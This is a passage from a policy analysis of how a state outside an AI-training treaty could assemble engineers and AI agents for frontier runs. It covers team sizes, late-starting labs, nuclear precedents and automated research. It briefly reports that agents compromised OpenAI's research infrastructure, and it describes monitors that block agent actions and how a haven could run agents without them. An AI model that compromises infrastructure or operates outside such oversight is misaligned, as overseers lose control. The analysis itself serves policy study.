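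Small teams have trained models at the scale of the treaty limit. Meta's 2023 paper on the original LLaMA had 14 authors, according to Blaze Media. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, just over half of the MIRI draft's limit. The 14 could use Meta's existing clusters and rely on the people who ran them, so a haven would need some additional staff for its data centre.

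Adding people does not speed up frontier training the way it speeds up other software projects. Luan told Heath that in an ordinary program, one engineer can build the save button while another handles cloud storage. A training run produces a single model, so each decision about pretraining affects the later stages and the speed of the finished model, sometimes unpredictably. He said the work has some of the worst diseconomies of scale he has seen outside sports teams, and that he would choose ten of the best people over 100 middling ones. Luan ran a small lab and was recruiting for it, so he had reason to praise small teams. Google's experience suggests that a frontier model needs a few people to make the decisions that affect everything and well over 100 others to do work that can be divided.

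### Organisations and countries

Counting organisations is in some ways more informative than counting people, because an organisation that has finished a large run has proved that its team can do it. But any such count relies on outside estimates of compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP under three sets of assumptions about investment and the number of developers.

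| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Models close to the largest run, in 2030 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

The last column counts models that use more than a tenth of the compute of the year's largest run. The historical median is three a year, so only a few teams at a time have had recent experience with runs of that size. In the conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep paying for the largest clusters. All of these are 2025 projections, not counts of what developers have since built.

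Epoch AI counts models, and one developer can account for several. Each model in the count represents a separate pretraining run that some team completed, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, appear as a single model. The count can include only models that their developers have announced, so it would miss a secret project.

The only developers known to have trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP are American. Outside estimates put xAI and OpenAI above that threshold, and Google and Anthropic have almost certainly passed it too. Meta trained Llama 3 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and several Chinese companies and the French company Mistral have probably passed 10^25. That makes roughly four or five companies above 10^26 FLOP and perhaps a dozen, in three countries, above 10^25. These counts are rough, and a single unannounced run could change the first.

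Compute thresholds also miss capable teams that had fewer chips. DeepSeek-R1, the model that Luan said had surprised the world, took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP according to Scher and colleagues, so it would not have put DeepSeek on either list. A haven that hired DeepSeek's engineers would get people who had never done a run at 10^25 FLOP but probably could.

Engineers don't always work in the country where their company is headquartered. Google is American, but some of the people who kept Gemini 2.0 Flash running worked in Paris. France would count as a home state for those engineers even if no French company had ever trained a large model. A treaty that tracked skilled people would have to cover more countries than those where the companies are headquartered.

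If all seven companies that Rao named had as many people on pretraining as Google, they would have between 1,050 and 1,400 pretraining staff in total. Google's team is probably larger than most, so the real total is likely to be lower, which fits Luan's "less than 1,000" quite well. Luan's figure is also consistent with about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, if no more than a fifth of them work on pretraining. Luan's 150 leaders would average about 20 at each of the seven companies.

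### Which figure matters for a haven

| Estimate | Whom it counts | Use to a haven |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Feinberg) | Operators on rotation for one 40-day run | The minimum to keep a run going after others have prepared it |
| 5 to 10 (OpenAI) | Insiders repeating a model they know | The size of team for a second attempt, not a first |
| 14 (LLaMA authors) | Authors of a model below the treaty limit | A guide to the core team for a run at that limit |
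| Under 150 (Luan) | Leaders worldwide | The pool for the hardest posts to fill |
| 150 to 200 (Borgeaud) | One company's daily pretraining staff | A guide to the team for a frontier run |
| Under 1,000 (Luan, Rao) | Leaders and strong contributors worldwide | The pool of people with frontier experience |
| 1,135 (Gemini 1.5) | Everyone credited on one model | Little, since many contributions were small |
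| About 5,000 (Scher and colleagues) | Technical staff at leading companies | A wider recruiting pool, which home states might watch |
| Tens of thousands (Scher and colleagues) | People with relevant skills | The pool from which a haven could train its own staff |

The small numbers in this table would not prevent a haven from staffing a run at the treaty limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. If each model had a team of 14, the size of Meta's LLaMA team, and nobody worked on two of them, between 700 and 1,400 people had already done this. Some people worked on several models, but many teams were larger than 14, and the number of such models has grown since. Epoch AI found that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, the draft's cap on further training of older models. A haven that needed 15 or 20 people could look for them among thousands,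 without approaching any of Luan's 150.

At frontier scale, a haven would need a much bigger team. It would start without the private software that might let OpenAI retrain GPT-4 with ten people, so it should plan for something closer to Google's 150 to 200. Using open-source training software and copying a published design would cover part of the difference. A haven that wanted only one model, and would accept one slightly behind the frontier, might manage with half as many people. A team smaller than that could not prepare data, run tests and build infrastructure at the same time.

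Most of that team would not need to be famous. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very quickly. Feinberg's experience as a recruiter also suggests this. He offered interviews to anyone who could work in New York and completed a demanding set of exercises, including building a language model's basic components, and told Peterman that the first response came within about a week. He was encouraging listeners to apply for jobs like his, so he may have made the path sound easier than it is.

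The leaders are harder to recruit. Luan advised surrounding the newcomers with "a couple of folks" who had already learned the lessons of earlier training runs. If a haven needed only two such people, it would have to attract just over 1% of Luan's 150. If it needed the ten he would pick for a good team, it would have to attract about 7%, all of whom already have jobs at companies that are trying hard to keep them. For comparison, ten people are 0.2% of the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. Luan's estimate matters most for a haven with frontier ambitions, but it is also among the least certain, because it is one man's answer in a conversation 16 months ago. He expected the number of people who can do important work to grow, so the pool is probably larger now.

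A haven also couldn't easily make up for missing leaders by hiring more infrastructure engineers, the group that Rao said was expanding. Feinberg said that at Google DeepMind, the researchers who design the training recipe also keep the run stable, and that the two roles can't be separated. Other companies may divide the labour differently, but combining the roles makes sense for the faults that are hardest to diagnose, because either a bad chip or a bad design may be the cause.

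An agreement would shrink the pool. Once members stopped training at the frontier, their engineers would stop gaining experience with larger clusters and new chips, and the number of people who had led a recent frontier run would begin to fall. A haven that recruited in the first year could hire people who had just done this work, but after five years its recruits' experience would be with older machines.

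## How quickly does the skill reach new teams?

A haven that could not hire enough people with frontier experience would need a team that learned the work as it went. Several laboratories have done this since 2023. The successful ones took about one and a half to two and a half years from their founding to produce a model that competed with the best of its kind. Laboratories that tried and failed attract less attention, so these cases probably make the process look faster than it usually is.

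### Four late starts

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with a dozen people from established laboratories, including Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. By July its staff also included people from Microsoft, Tesla and the University of Toronto, according to McBride (2023). An early prototype came close to Meta's LLaMA 2 70B with about half the training resources of comparable models, according to a wiki, *Timeline of xAI*. xAI launched its chatbot Grok that November after two months of training. According to Fortune (2023), the company conceded that the model fell short of GPT-4, which it said had used more data and compute. In July 2024 xAI began training on 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee. Grok 3, which was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, followed in February 2025, 23 months after xAI's founding.

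xAI has struggled to keep that place. SpaceX, which now runs its data centres, ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the Memphis site to its others. It rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, who cites Bloomberg. In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that they were his way of catching up. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, relays this from an article based on five unnamed insiders. Experienced people and the world's largest cluster had taken xAI to the frontier, but 18 months later its owner thought it needed to catch up again.

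DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund set up in 2023, hired mostly in China. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart for the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, traces the careers of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations Johnston and Zegart could establish, 53.5% had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had worked or studied in the United States, and most of them are now in China. In the first round of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent only a year in the United States.

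The 80 people with American experience are a minority, but they may matter disproportionately. They are the most cited group, and only ten of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese careers. But affiliations don't show what someone learned, and a year in an American university department teaches little about keeping 2,000 chips working together. Most of DeepSeek's engineers probably learned that at DeepSeek. In April 2026 the company released DeepSeek V4, which it said rivalled the leading closed American models on major benchmarks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

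Moonshot, a Beijing company also founded in 2023, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token, and its design closely follows DeepSeek-V3. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) lists the changes, such as 384 experts instead of 256. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Kimi K2 solved 65.8% of the problems. Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier, solved 72.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 54.6%. The comparison left out models that reason at length before answering, which were then the strongest, so the gap between Kimi K2 and the best models was wider than these scores show.

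Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and came out in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, summarise British and American government tests that compared its hacking ability with that of the best closed models. One test had 41 tasks, each of which required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. It still beat every earlier open-weight model on this test. In a simulated company network, it completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they were comparing maximum ability, and they tested only hacking.

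South Korea's government has been funding AI teams that started late. In 2025 it opened a contest to build a domestic model, chose five teams from 15 applicants, and planned to eliminate some of them every six months or so. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total budget at about $350 million. The government offered each company about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage, the maker of Solar Open, accepted.

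One contestant, the telephone company SK Telecom, had trained language models before ChatGPT came out in 2022 but came late to large training runs. It built the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 in about four months, according to its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The successor, A.X K2, came out in July 2026 and led a group of strong open-weight models on several mathematics tests, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). It lagged on agent tasks, scoring 36% on a test of command-line work, against 65.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. SK Telecom says it had done only limited reinforcement learning for such tasks.

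The contest's most surprising result came from Motif, a startup with fewer than 30 people. It spun out of a Korean AI infrastructure company in February 2025 and released its first model that June, with only 2.6 billion parameters. Thirteen months later it released Motif 3, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. It ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

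The government eliminated Motif anyway, because the judges rated its model lower for usability. Kan and colleagues think the company may now have to leave Korea to find money and chips. A haven could offer both, and would get a complete team that had already worked together.

Korean officials gave mixed assessments of how far behind their teams were. On the day of the results, the deputy science minister said the gap to the world's best models had narrowed. But his ministry was considering a major restructuring of the contest because it judged the gap significant, according to Money Today (2026). Seo (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the four teams earned an average of 9.48 out of 25 points for their scores on the index. Motif earned 11.9 points for a score of 47, so the average score was probably a little under 40.

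### What the late starters have matched

Except for xAI, these laboratories did their known large runs at a similar scale. The table uses the companies' own figures for chips and time. It estimates compute with the rule of thumb, except for A.X K1, where it gives SK Telecom's planned budget.

| Model | Release | Chips | Length of run | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
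| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | about 2 months | 3.3 × 10^24 | at most 3% (Grok 3, two months later) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | H800s, number undisclosed | undisclosed | 3.0 × 10^24 | 0.6% (Grok 4) |
| A.X K1 | January 2026 | 1,024 H200s, later 1,536 | 75 days planned | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.5% (Grok 4) |
| A.X K2 | July 2026 | 512 B200s | about 70 days | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.3% (Grok 4) |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The H200 and B200 are newer and faster.

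All four runs used between 1.6 and 3.3 times the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A haven that wanted only to exceed that limit would be attempting something a telephone company did twice in a year.

The late starters have also improved without using more compute. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 with less compute than A.X K1, but K2 scored 45.8% on one set of hard mathematics problems, up from K1's 1%. The company credits better data. It had about 16 trillion tokens ready, roughly twice what its chips could process in time, so it selected the most useful half. For SK Telecom at least, a shortage of chips limited the size of the run before a lack of skill did.

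The cases provide much less evidence about frontier scale. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 30 times larger than DeepSeek-V3's, and the only late starter known to have completed one recruited its founding team from companies already at the frontier.

### How the skill travels

A new team can build much of a competitive model from methods and data that others have published. SK Telecom had to decide how large a model to build before it knew how fast its chips would run. It used DeepSeek's report to estimate a sustained speed of 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, then multiplied that by 1,024 chips and 75 days to get a budget of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It used published formulas to choose the model's size, learning rate and batch size. For A.X K2, it adopted DeepSeek's method for handling long texts with less computation and used a large collection of web text that Nvidia had released.

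The parts don't always work together. During reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another updates the model. SK Telecom's two programs rounded numbers to 8 bits in different ways, because its new B200 chips defaulted to a newer format than the open-source generation software supported. The model's rewards collapsed. A standard correction didn't help, and the company had to patch the training software to make both programs round the same way. It published what went wrong and how it fixed it, so other teams with those chips can avoid the problem. Moonshot also published a fix, for a problem with a promising optimizer called Muon. In a test with a 53-billion-parameter model, some of the model's internal scores grew past 1,000, which usually means that training is about to become unstable. Its engineers added a rule that shrinks the relevant parameters whenever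 a score passes 100, and the full run then processed 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

Open laboratories also publish practical records of their training runs, as Meta did with its OPT-175B logbook. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, released with its code, the exact order of its training data, 140 checkpoints and a log of incidents. The model's loss spiked twice during training. Each time, the team trained for a few more steps so that others could study the damaged model, then went back to an earlier checkpoint. Newcomers can use such records to learn what a failing run looks like without paying for one.

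People who change employers bring knowledge that the reports leave out, and xAI is the clearest case. The Korean teams' lack of interest in recruiting abroad could mean that they did not need foreign experts, or that $1.4 million was too little to attract any.

Vendors also help new teams. When xAI started its Memphis cluster, Musk credited Nvidia and other supporting companies as well as his own staff. In Korea, the government rented about 3,000 H100 equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams in the first round, so those teams did not have to build their own clusters. Kan and colleagues argue that Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to support national projects, because its sales could otherwise depend on very few customers. A treaty would probably deny a haven this help, since Nvidia is American and the members would also be trying to keep its chips out of the haven.

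A new team can get better results by distilling a stronger model, without learning how to run a cluster. The White House has accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on a large scale. If distillation accounts for much of the late starters' progress, their benchmark scores overstate their engineering skill, though they would still have had to complete the pretraining runs themselves.

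Distillation can also be done openly. SK Telecom used stronger open-source models to write some of its training text, and a strong outside model to supply reference answers for reinforcement learning. A haven could do the same with any open-weight model it had downloaded. But it could not easily surpass that model by distilling it, and the members could deny it access to newer ones.

### Tacit knowledge and two nuclear precedents

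The strongest reason to doubt that documents are enough is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues and that written instructions don't fully convey. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They found that equations and computer programs could not replace the designers' judgement, which came from tests and from years of work beside experienced colleagues. Later nuclear states also took at least as long as the first. The United States needed about three years. The Soviet Union took four, although its spies had obtained American design information, and Britain took five, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing weapons, the skill could die out with the people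 who had it, and a new programme would have to reinvent much of it.

R. Scott Kemp reached a very different conclusion about gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined past centrifuge programmes and found that small teams often succeeded with little foreign help. He therefore doubted that export controls could stop a determined state.

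The two findings can be reconciled. The need for tacit knowledge did not stop the Soviet Union or Britain from building the bomb, and centrifuge builders also had to learn by doing. The difference lies largely in how easily a team can practise. A centrifuge team can build one machine, watch it break and build another, whereas a bomb programme can't test a complete design until it has enough scarce nuclear material.

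Training at around 10^24 FLOP looks like Kemp's centrifuge case. A group of fewer than 30 people learned it in 17 months, and DeepSeek did it with engineers who had mostly never worked outside China. Both teams could practise on small models, which cost little, and a failed run on 500 chips would have set them back by weeks. However, AI teams had a great deal of foreign help from published work, while a centrifuge team would have had much less to read because governments kept the best designs secret. This makes the AI case more worrying where havens are concerned, because nobody can withdraw the reports and code that are already public.

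Training at frontier scale looks more like the nuclear weapons work MacKenzie and Spinardi studied. Nobody can rehearse a run on 100,000 chips cheaply, and the leading companies publish little about theirs. The people who have trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP also come from closely related laboratories. OpenAI recruited some of its first researchers from Google, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and xAI hired from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This pattern would appear if the skill moved with people, but also if only those companies could afford the chips. Chinese companies might have passed 10^26 FLOP by now if American export controls had not restricted their chips.

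### Catching up and leading

Training a model at a new scale is much harder than training at a scale someone has already reached, because the first team doesn't know which of its problems have solutions. OpenAI thinks it could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people now. Other teams also benefit, though less, from knowing that a design works. Moonshot knew that DeepSeek-V3's design would train successfully, so it could spend its effort on a better optimizer.

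Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no state can train models at the leaders' pace. The cost of the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. But if an agreement froze the frontier, a haven would not have to do anything new until its training runs exceeded the largest one that members had completed.

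A haven without experienced staff would still have to repeat runs that few people outside the leading companies have seen. The most detailed public account of a very large training run is Meta's report on Llama 3, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's account of fault tolerance on about 98,000 GPUs covers part of what a larger run needs. Beyond that scale, the haven would have to rediscover many of the solutions itself, and every mistake would tie up tens of thousands of chips. xAI took 23 months with people who already knew the work. A haven that trained its own team from scratch would probably need longer, even if its chips arrived on the first day.

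## Can AI agents do the engineers' work?

A haven that could neither hire experienced engineers nor wait two years for its own to learn might turn to AI agents. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code or watching a training run. At the leading companies, agents now do much of the routine work of training, while people still make most of the high-stakes decisions. How much agents would help a haven depends on which ones it can get. The companies with the best agents are American, and the United States would probably lead any agreement.

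### What agents do inside the leading companies

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

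The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, from August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running a trained model. The high success rate on monitoring would be good news for a haven, because runs need watching day and night. The low rate on serving code matters for training too, because reinforcement learning relies on such code, as SK Telecom found when its rewards collapsed.

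The 79% is the success rate on monitoring tasks, not the share of faults that agents caught. Correctly reporting that a healthy run has no problems presumably counts as a success, so uneventful runs may have raised the figure. The average also doesn't show whether the failures were mostly trivial or included faults that waste a week.

OpenAI had published similar measurements in September, also under the title *Research acceleration* (2026). For those, an AI agent classified each task's outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

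Some of the September evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. A new team in a haven would have no other teams nearby to ask, so an agent that can answer these questions might be more useful to it than to OpenAI.

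Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research, and counts overseeing the training as engineering. Anthropic's index of how automated this work is covers both. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents. Its model Claude studied how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with Claude, but none was fully autonomous.

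The index deserves some suspicion because Claude is rating itself, although the finding that nothing ran without people is hardly flattering. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic of how engineers and agents divide the work. Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. An engineer at Anthropic can probably tell whether the repair is good, but an inexperienced engineer in a haven might have to approve it without being able to judge it.

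Agents can also interrupt training. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks while staff strengthened the controls. OpenAI had a large staff to do this. A haven that relied on agents because it was short of people would struggle to notice such a problem, let alone fix it.

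### Choosing what to try next

Choosing experiments is harder than running them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models choose experiments. Its eight research tasks included selecting pretraining data and training a small language model. In each task, the model proposed an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried it out on a single H100. The model then studied the results and proposed another experiment, until it had used 40 hours of the chip's time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do the tasks under the same conditions. They compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

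They scored each model by how much chip time it saved:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach it

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it reached the same results in less than half the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the models' advantage varied greatly between tasks. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

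A haven would want to hire experts like these, so the result is striking. But the tasks were small, needing no more than one chip each, and came with a quick, reliable score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score, so the models had to invent their own measure of progress. The multiplier of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be chance. The experts always had the score, and they might also have done worse without it.

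The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. That habit would be worrying in a frontier run, where an engineer has to decide whether a bump in the loss is noise.

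None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The result therefore reflects the limits of what anyone can invent with 40 hours on one chip more than it reflects a human advantage. A haven that copied published designs would not need many new ideas.

TasteVal also covers only part of a researcher's judgement. It tests how well a model designs experiments and learns from them, but not whether the model can pick a problem worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn think that the models have improved mainly at tuning settings and adapting known methods, and that progress may slow if further gains depend on new ideas. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often could not get far beyond their first solution, and an agent that settles for its first answer would be of little use when a fault has several possible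 causes. Newer models keep going for longer. Fable 5.1 was still improving its result after 30 of the 40 hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

### The tasks of a training run

The table matches this evidence to the engineers' tasks in keeping a frontier training run going. The ratings are judgements, because the companies' categories don't correspond exactly to those tasks.

| Task | Automation at the leading companies, late 2026 | What people still do |
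|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, restarts, dead chips | Largely automated, mostly by ordinary software | Replace hardware, redesign the system for a larger scale |
| Watching the run, fixing familiar infrastructure problems | Largely automated | Approve repairs, handle what agents miss |
| Small test runs | Partly automated | Judge which results will hold at full size |
| Splitting the model and tuning its speed | Partly automated | Adapt the code to new chips, networks and designs |
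| Faults with several possible causes, silent data corruption | Partly automated at best | Decide what to suspect and how much work to discard |
| Launching, pausing or scaling up a run | Still done by people | Make the decision and answer for it |

The rating for faults with several possible causes is the most uncertain. One engineer found the GPT-4.5 team's most misleading bug by reading, line by line, code that seemed unlikely to be at fault. Agents can read a great deal of code cheaply, so a team could have several of them check every possible cause at once. Agents may therefore be better at this kind of debugging than their general record on judgement suggests. They would be less help with a learning problem that appears only after 25,000 steps, because testing each explanation could tie up thousands of chips.

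The last row follows OpenAI's own division of work between people and agents. In September, OpenAI wrote that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output.

The division of work between people and agents is shifting, though. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop", and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

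### Which agents a haven could get

All the best results above come from closed models, which customers use over the internet while the developer keeps the parameters. Access to them can end overnight, as it did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

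A haven would be more likely than an ally to have its access to agents cut off, and this might happen halfway through a training run, after it had built its procedures around them. It could try to get access through customers in other countries, but members might watch for that too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on AI research, including monitoring what people ask AI models to do.

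Open-weight models carry no such risk, because nobody can recall a file the haven has already downloaded. They are weaker, but TasteVal suggests a haven could tolerate the difference.

| Model | Chip-time efficiency (best expert = 1) | Final result (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
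| Kimi K2.5 (Kimi K3's predecessor) | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Kimi K3 was about a fifth as efficient as Opus 5.5, a gap of about seven months at the rate the best models have been improving. But when both could use the full 40 hours, its final result, measured as improvement over a deliberately poor baseline, was much closer to Opus 5.5's. A haven with time and chips to spare for experiments could get good work out of Kimi K3. Its inefficiency would matter more to a haven short of chips, because it would use more chip time on unproductive experiments.

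AI agents also need chips. Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each takes all the memory of 35 H100s, and running the model takes more. A haven training at the treaty limit on 400 H100s would need almost a tenth of its chips to run a single copy, though one copy could serve several agents at once. The same 35 chips would be a negligible share of a frontier-scale cluster.

The controls for running a model safely are harder to copy than the model itself. Anthropic's software checks its agents' actions before they take effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most serious. A haven that downloaded an open-weight model would not get these controls, so it would have to build its own or run the agents on its cluster without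 them.

An agreement would also limit how good a haven's agents could become. If members stopped training stronger models, no better open-weight models would appear, and the haven would have only those already public at signing unless it trained a stronger one itself. The date of signing therefore matters a great deal. In TasteVal, Kimi K3 was about five times as efficient as Kimi K2.5. If an agreement were signed after another jump of that size, the haven would have agents better than the human experts at choosing small experiments.

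### Fewer people, or a wider gap

There is a good case that agents reduce the size of the team a haven needs. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Taken at face value, this means a team of 90 to 120 with such agents could do what Google's 150 to 200 pretraining staff would do without them. The reduction would be smaller with Kimi K3. A survey answer about a hypothetical trade is also weak evidence, especially from people whose employer sells the agents. But even half that reduction would help a haven that was struggling to recruit.

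Agents would mainly reduce the need for operators and infrastructure engineers. A haven would still need people who could decide when to stop a run, and they were already the hardest to find. If agents cut the team from 150 to 100 but the haven still needed the same ten leaders, it would save money but depend almost as much on Luan's pool of 150 as before.

Agents could instead help the leaders more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was accelerating the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Lorica's *AI Is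 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

A haven with weaker agents and less experienced people would fall further behind a competitor that was speeding up like this, and would struggle to copy the methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

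That gap opens while the leaders are still racing, so it matters most before an agreement or if one collapses. If an agreement held, the better agents in member states would do little to slow a haven down, and the haven could still use open-weight agents.

Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that automation would make an agreement harder to check in some ways and easier in others. Today inspectors could concentrate on a fairly small group of skilled people. If AI systems take over the research, people outside that group could do it too, and a model is much easier to copy and hide than a scientist. Smaller models can run on consumer hardware. But governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than they could monitor people, without raising the same legal and moral objections.

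Close monitoring could make an agreement easier to check inside member states, but it would do nothing about a downloaded model running on a haven's own chips, which inspectors couldn't reach. Research based on that model's suggestions would also be hard to detect from outside. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers came up with around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing, too little for any known method to detect reliably. Many ideas that work at that scale fail in larger models, so a haven would still need a bigger cluster to find out which ones were worth using.

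Scher's list also includes keeping models that can do AI research from spreading, the measure on it most relevant to havens. This has to be done before a developer publishes a model's parameters, so it is too late for Kimi K3.

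## What did Abu Dhabi's Falcon programme achieve, and who built it?

A haven that needed people as well as AI agents could bring them in from abroad, as Abu Dhabi has already tried to do. In 2023, its government-funded Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released the Falcon language models, which were among the best of their time. Three engineers from LightOn, a Paris startup, ran the pretraining. By that autumn they had left and were founding their own company.

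### An institute that bought in its skill

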